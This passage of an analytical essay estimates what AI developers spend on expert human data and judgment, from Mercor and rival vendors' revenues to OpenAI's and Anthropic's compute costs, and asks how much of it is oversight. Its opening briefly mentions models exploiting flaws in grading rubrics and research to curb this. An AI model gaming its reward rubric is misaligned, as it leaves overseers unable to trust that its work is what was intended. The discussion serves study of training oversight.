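Researchers are trying to limit this without calling the experts back. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way for models to find and repair a rubric's flaws before training starts. Epoch AI's interviewees still named exploitation as a top concern and said that preventing it takes many rounds of changes to tasks and environments. If an expert had to spend another five hours on repairs after every 1,000 attempts, the cost would stay at or above 50 cents an attempt, however long the task remained in use.

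### Tasks that become too easy

A task also stops being useful for training once the model can do it reliably. GRPO, the training algorithm that Gunjal and Mahmoud used, compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. If all 16 answers pass, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. This happens 85% of the time on a task that the model passes 99% of the time. A task that it passes only 1% of the time is equally uninformative, because all 16 attempts usually fail. Rubrics that give partial credit stay useful for longer, since two good answers can still differ on some criteria.

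Developers need new tasks of the right difficulty as their models improve. Some of Mercor's clients want only problems that current models fail, which contractors said are surprisingly hard to find. One retail specialist was writing requests for inventory dashboards that a model would fail to complete. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. At $100 an hour, that would cut the cost per task from $800 to $350. Another contractor told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that a client had also sharply cut the time per task and that she wasn't paid for work that ran over.

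The retail specialist responded by asking chatbots how to make her tasks harder, then asking another chatbot to make the result sound human-written. Data companies forbid this because their clients are paying for human expertise, and data company employees described filtering out AI-written work as a constant struggle.

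## What frontier developers spend on human judgment

AI developers rarely publish what they pay people to write tasks and judge answers, so most of the evidence comes from the data companies that sell them this work. Little of it is from audited accounts. Most is from company statements, leaked documents, outside estimates and anonymous sources, and some of the most repeated figures are one month's sales multiplied by twelve.

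### What model developers pay Mercor

Mercor has the best-documented sales. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026), which draws on the company's financial documents, reports gross revenue (what customers paid, before Mercor paid its contractors) of $614 million for the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts 2025 at about $361 million.

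About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The amount these developers and their rivals paid is therefore

0.91 × $614 million = about $559 million in six months

Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report. That would be about $373 million of the developers' money. The contractors earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to the AI newsletter Data Phoenix. If that average hasn't changed much, the developers bought about 4.4 million hours of work, or six months of full-time work for 4,400 people.

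That is close to the five million hours, costing $500 million, in the earlier example of long expert checks. But the hours developers pay for go into writing tasks and rubrics as well as judging answers.

Few of the contractors work full time. Data Phoenix reports that in October 2025 Mercor was paying over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 of them. That is about $50 each, or about 35 minutes of work at the average rate.

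### Why $614 million and $2 billion can both be right

In July 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote on X that the company had reached an annualized run rate of $2 billion, up from $1 billion four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $2 billion means about $167 million in one month, while the half-year total averages $102 million a month.

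If June brought in $167 million, the previous five months averaged $89 million. That fits Foody's claim about the spring, since an annual rate of $1 billion is $83 million a month. The pay figures also fit. Two-thirds of $167 million is about $111 million, or $3.7 million a day, and Outlook Business reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day. These checks are weaker than an audit because all the figures come from Mercor.

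Run rates can mislead when a company grows this fast. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's run rate was $760 million at the end of 2025, more than twice its revenue for that year. Steady growth from there to $2 billion in June would have produced about $690 million in revenue in the first half, not $614 million. Either Sacra's estimate is too high or much of the growth came late in the half-year. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in late March, which may have held back sales in the spring.

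Mercor announced on November 10 that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Sacra puts Mercor's run rate at the end of October at $3 billion, already above the $2.8 billion the company had told investors to expect by the end of the year.

Mercor's valuation is weak evidence of what model developers will spend, because investors also expect sales to other customers. Mercor has forecast that foundation-model companies will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of its growth coming from startups and large companies that want to evaluate or train their own AI systems.

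### The other sellers

Mercor has several large competitors. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that micro1's gross run rate rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, and that Handshake passed $1 billion earlier in 2026. Micro1's net revenue is $150 million to $200 million a year, so 60–70% of what its customers pay goes to its workers, a share similar to Mercor's.

Surge AI specializes in preference data and expert feedback. Reuters reported in 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million at Scale AI. Scale had supplied labelers for OpenAI's early language-model projects.

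Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which valued the company at $29 billion, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). This does not count as spending on human judgment, because Meta bought part of a company. Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, also became Meta's chief AI officer.

The deal also makes the growth of Scale's rivals harder to interpret. Data Phoenix describes reports that AI developers cut ties with Scale afterward, to Mercor's benefit, so some of Mercor's new revenue is money that developers were already spending elsewhere. Scale's own revenue is also an imprecise measure, because the company has two core businesses, supplying data for frontier models and building applications that run on them, according to a press release about its new chief executive (Scale AI, 2026). Its customers include governments and the Mayo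 Clinic.

| Seller | Gross revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Financial documents, not known to be audited |
| Mercor | $2 billion a year, as of June 2026 | Chief executive's statement |
| Mercor | $3 billion a year, as of October 2026 | Outside estimate |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion a year, 2026 | Press report |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year, 2026 | One unnamed source |
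| Surge AI | Over $1 billion in 2024 | Unnamed sources |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | Press report |

Mercor's June rate and the figures for the other four add up to roughly $5 billion a year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it mixes run rates with annual totals and 2024 figures with 2026 ones.

According to September 2025 press reports citing unnamed sources, Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend about $1 billion on data in 2025, including experts and RL environments, and about $8 billion in 2030. Neither company has confirmed its actual spending.

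Developers also use their own staff. Meta drafted engineers in its Applied AI unit, which has 6,500 people, to label data, as Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports. No supplier's revenue includes that work, and it can be expensive. If 1,000 engineers spent half their time on it, and each cost $300,000 a year, the labeling would cost $150 million a year. (Both numbers are invented.)

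### Human data against compute

OpenAI's 2025 accounts are the strongest evidence of what developers spend overall. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, used audited documents that he says the Financial Times verified. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports from the same documents that research and development cost $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 amount, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power.

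If OpenAI did spend $1 billion on data in 2025, that was about 5% of its research and development costs and equal to about 9% of what it paid Microsoft from its research budget.

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 IPO filing that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. This covers both training models and running them for customers. Mercor's sales to all model developers over the same six months were about 6% of that amount. If only half of Anthropic's spending was for training and research, Mercor's sales would equal about 12% of that half.

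Those percentages are too high for Anthropic because at least four other model developers also buy from Mercor, but they leave out anything Anthropic buys from Mercor's competitors. A direct figure for Anthropic would be better. If it spent half of the reported $1 billion on RL environments in those six months, that was equal to 5.6% of its compute spending.

These figures are far from Zhu and Kang's estimate that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, mainly because of what Zhu and Kang counted as compute.

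Zhu and Kang counted only the final training runs of six models. If Surge and Scale accounted for most of the labeling revenue in their estimate, about $1.9 billion, a ratio of labeling to computing costs of 3.1 implies that the six runs cost roughly $600 million in total, or $100 million each. OpenAI alone spent 13 times that total on research and development in 2024. Developers also buy labels for their earlier experiments, so the estimate compares the cost of nearly all the labels with the cost of a small part of the computing.

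Dividing the $1.9 billion by OpenAI's entire research budget gives 24%, but that budget also includes salaries and presumably the labels themselves. If Microsoft's share was the same in 2024 as in 2025, computing made up about $4.3 billion of the budget, and dividing by that amount gives 43%. This is too high as an estimate for the industry, since Surge and Scale sold to many developers and the $4.3 billion is OpenAI's alone.

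Developers can keep using labels after the year they buy them. Meta trained each Llama 3 reward model on every label it had collected by then, and a rubric can grade attempts by several generations of models. When spending grows quickly, estimates of how much a model depends on human data vary greatly with the year of spending used. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to $1.23 billion a year, 3.4 times its 2025 revenue. Using the 2026 figure for a model trained early in 2026 on data bought in 2025 would overstate its dependence on human data by a factor of 3.4.

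Zhu and Kang used revenue, which is the right measure of what developers pay, but wages better measure the amount of human labor. If wages make up the same share of revenue as at Mercor, a ratio of 3.1 based on revenue is about 2.1 based on wages.

The difference may grow. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% for 2030. At that margin, at most 44 cents of each dollar would reach contractors, compared with about 67 cents now. Part of the price already pays for computing, since Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

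The comparisons come out as follows:

| Human data counted | Compute counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Main labeling firms' revenue, 2024 | Final runs of six models | 310% |
| Surge and Scale's revenue, 2024 | OpenAI's research computing, 2024 (estimated) | 43% |
| OpenAI's expected spending on data, 2025 | OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft, 2025 | 9% |
| Mercor's sales to all model developers, first half of 2026 | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | 6% |

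The third row is the most useful because both amounts are for the same company and year, although the first is a forecast from unnamed people. It suggests that a large developer spends roughly a tenth as much on human data as on research computing, but the public information is also consistent with a few percent or 20%.

Zhu and Kang's ratio still applies to the narrower case of a company that copies a known recipe without paying for the experiments that led to it. Such a company may well spend more on labels than on computing. For the small models in *Balancing the Budget*, labeling cost thousands of times as much as computing.

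Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think spending on data could eventually equal spending on compute. If that had been true of Anthropic in the first half of 2026, it would have spent $8.95 billion on data, 16 times what Mercor billed all model developers. Spending on compute is also growing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

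### How much of it is oversight

Much of what developers buy with this money in 2026 is material for teaching models to do new kinds of work. A minority of the money goes to the oversight Christiano and Amodei had in mind in 2016, which was judging whether a system does what its designer intended.

Mercor (2025) wrote in an earlier funding announcement that professionals can now "codify workflows as evaluations" from which models learn. The lawyers and bankers who build simulated companies are mainly doing this. Micro1 also pays hundreds of people to record how they handle objects at home, as training data for robots, and it generates descriptions of videos automatically. It can sell some of its data to several customers at a gross margin of 80–90%. The market figures count this revenue as human data, though some of it involves no human judgment.

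No public account separates spending on skills from spending on intended behavior. Human safety labels made up about 1% of the reward model's data in OpenAI's earlier work on rules, while harmlessness comparisons made up 27% of the human labels for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. Applying those shares to the $559 million gives a range of about $6 million to $150 million spent on intended behavior in six months. Neither share describes what developers bought in 2026, and expert tasks probably take up a larger part of the budget now, which would push the true figure toward the lower end.

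The two purposes are also hard to separate in principle. In the chest pain rubric, the criterion about medicines teaches the model medical skill, and the one about false reassurance teaches it not to mislead a frightened person. One doctor writes both criteria in the same 15 minutes, and the developer receives a single invoice for them.

Both criteria count as oversight under the definition of prosaic alignment, since a model that leaves out an important question isn't doing what the patient wants. On this view, nearly all expert rubrics are oversight, and developers spend billions of dollars a year on oversight. A narrower view counts only judgments about failures that users are unlikely to notice, such as a hidden flaw in code or a convincing false claim. Early worries about cost were mostly about these judgments.

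### A burden or an investment

The figures could be read as confirming the worry about the cost of human oversight. In 2017, contractors taught an agent an Atari game in about five hours for $36. Model developers now buy millions of hours of work from one company every six months, at more than ten times the hourly pay. AI feedback has lowered the cost of an ordinary comparison from $1.30 to about a cent, but developers have not cut their total spending on people. They have moved people to work that models can't yet do, which costs more per hour.

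The sales figures don't show human judgment shrinking as a share of total costs, which Christiano had hoped would happen. Mercor's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026 was 3.4 times its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic spent 3.8 times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. If Mercor is typical, spending on human data is growing about as fast as spending on compute. But Mercor has probably grown faster than the whole market, because it gained customers from Scale.

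This evidence doesn't refute Christiano's argument. He expected developers to go on using cheap signals to teach the task itself, but office work has few of them, so developers now pay experts to create them. Spending on teaching skills has grown. Spending on teaching whatever else people want may be small, either because little is needed, as he hoped, or because developers aren't buying enough human judgment.

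The other explanation is that developers buy human judgment because it is profitable. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of the same period a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use its models for software and office work, which are the kinds of work experts are paid to teach models. Mercor's sales to all model developers would have been 3.4% of that revenue. A company can easily justify a cost of that size if it makes the product noticeably better, even without a law or safety policy requiring it.

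Developers' behavior fits the commercial reading better, because companies that saw human judgment mainly as a cost of safety would be trying to buy less of it. Instead, Meta put its own engineers on labeling, and OpenAI reportedly planned to spend eight times as much on data in 2030 as in 2025.

But a company can spend $1 billion a year on experts and still skip judgments whose absence its customers wouldn't notice. At $100 an hour, 100,000 five-hour checks for subtle flaws in its models' work would cost $50 million, about 5% of that budget and under half a percent of OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft for research. A large developer could afford them, but the public figures don't show whether any company buys such checks, or how many.
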